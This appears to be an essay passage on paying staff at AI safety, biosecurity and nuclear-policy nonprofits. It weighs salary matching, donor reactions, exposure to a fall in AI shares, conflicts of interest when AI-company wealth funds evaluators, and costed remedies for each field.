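If a nonprofit pays a researcher $1.28 million and its operations manager $120,000, it may find the manager harder to keep. Companies also have large pay gaps, but they don't usually ask staff to accept low pay for a mission. A colleague who gave up a company salary five years ago may also wonder why the new researcher didn't have to. Raising everyone's pay in proportion would solve this, but few organisations could afford it.

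Resentment can also spread between employers, as it did among the Food and Drug Administration's centres. A funder that matches company pay only at METR could prompt similar complaints of poaching from SecureBio or a university. Funders could reduce the harm by agreeing on pay ranges for their grantees, but they should take legal advice first, because competing employers can break American competition law by fixing wages together. Publishing salary data and letting each nonprofit set its own pay would be safer.

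Many donors dislike high charity salaries, and they can look up the largest ones in American tax filings. A retired teacher who gives $50 a month may stop after reading that the money helps to pay a millionaire. This matters little to an organisation with one rich funder, but one that relies on thousands of small donors could lose more in donations by matching industry pay for a few staff than their added skill is worth. High pay can still be a good use of a grant if one expert does work that five cheaper ones can't. However, the charity has to be able to show this, and AI safety research rarely has results that a lay donor can check.

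### If AI shares fall

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. A crash would therefore also cut the budgets of the organisations that scrutinise them. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the main AI companies were to lose 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent said the AI model Claude had estimated 10 per cent and that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that established funders such as Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to such a fall.

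A fall in the value of Anthropic's stock would threaten pay matching less than the rest of a nonprofit's budget, because the cost of matching would fall too. If the stock lost 80 per cent of its value, the founders' pledge would shrink from $112 billion to $22 billion. The average Anthropic employee's yearly stock would fall from $830,000 to $166,000, and the cost of matching 500 people would fall from $390 million to about $58 million. Their ordinary salaries would still cost $252 million, so the total bill would fall by about half while donations fell by four fifths.

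Philanthropy saw such a collapse in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in the effective altruism movement, lost his fortune with the failure of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The staff of FTX's main grantmaking fund resigned within days and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promises. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) reports that the movement is still reckoning with the collapse as it awaits the AI windfall. Donors can avoid a repeat by selling shares when they make a commitment and handing over several years' money at once. They would give up any later rise in the share price, but that is a reasonable trade for being able to promise someone a job.

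### Evaluators and the money of those they evaluate

According to Berger, the OpenAI Foundation holds roughly half of the expected AI wealth, and donors connected with Anthropic hold the rest. METR has a policy against donations from frontier AI companies and their employees. If it followed the spirit of that policy, almost none of this wealth could directly fund its researchers' salaries, even though they are among the people for whom matching industry pay would matter most.

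The policy is sensible because it guards against a conflict of interest. An evaluator might get 60 per cent of its budget from Anthropic employees and find a serious fault in Claude a week before many of them can sell their shares. Even if none of them complained, the evaluator's managers would know that reporting the fault could lower the share price and put their funding at risk. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would be an even worse source of money, because the company owns it outright.

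An intermediary such as Coefficient can put some distance between donor and evaluator. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and it can mix Anthropic employees' gifts with Good Ventures' money. A donor who gives 5 per cent of the money has less power than one who gives all of it, but if all the donors work at the same company, bad news about its models could reduce all their wealth at once.

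An irrevocable endowment would give evaluators more independence, provided the donors have no say over who gets the posts and the fund sells its AI shares immediately, so that evaluators don't own part of a company they are testing. A public levy on AI companies would give them more still, since the companies would have to pay regardless of what the evaluators found, but it needs legislation. Until one of these exists, evaluators may have to rely on scarcer money from unconnected donors and leave the AI fortunes to fund research that doesn't involve evaluating particular companies.

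### Which remedies suit biosecurity

A funder could easily afford to match business pay for ordinary biosecurity jobs. Raising the pay of 100 scientists from SecureBio's $140,000 midpoint to the $173,000 business median for microbiologists would cost $3.3 million a year, about as much as fully matching industry pay for four AI researchers. Closing the gap for 100 university microbiologists would cost $7.3 million a year. None of these salaries would trigger the excise tax on pay above $1 million. A partial raise is also more likely to work in biosecurity than in AI.

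Matching frontier AI companies would cost another $170,000 for each of the same 100 scientists, or $17 million in total, based on the midpoint of Anthropic's advertised range and excluding equity. A funder would do better to reserve such offers for the few who test AI models for biological danger. AI companies have less use for biologists who analyse wastewater or study outbreaks, so funders have less need to compete for them.

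For the officials whom the government has pushed out since 2025, a secure post matters more than a raise. Employing 30 people at $200,000 each, including benefits, would cost a nonprofit $6 million a year. The White House biosecurity team had 30 people at its largest. The former officials could keep working on pandemic plans and return to government when it wanted them. Contracts of three to five years would work better than annual grants, which would leave people looking for other work every autumn.

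### Which remedies suit nuclear policy

Raising 500 federal nuclear engineers to the median pay at power companies would cost about $8 million a year, 2 per cent of the cost for 500 AI researchers. But Section 209 makes it illegal for a foundation to supplement their salaries. A funder could instead pay for reactor safety research at universities, from which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could borrow experts, or for scholarships that increase the supply of engineers. Only Congress and the agencies can raise the salaries of permanent staff.

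Policy analysts need posts, and 50 of them at $150,000 each, including office costs, would cost $7.5 million a year or require an endowment of $150 million at a 5 per cent return. After the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal, an endowment is attractive because no later change in a foundation's strategy can end it. But it could also keep paying for expertise that is no longer needed, such as knowledge of a lapsed treaty. Funding the same posts for 20 years would take about $93 million at the same return and would let a later funder choose what to study next.

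Bridging fellowships could help people who leave the International Atomic Energy Agency when their seven years there end. Funding 20 one-year fellowships at $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year. Former inspectors could use the time to write up what they learned and train their successors while looking for a permanent job. The funder should pay them only after they have left the agency, so that no serving inspector depends on private money.
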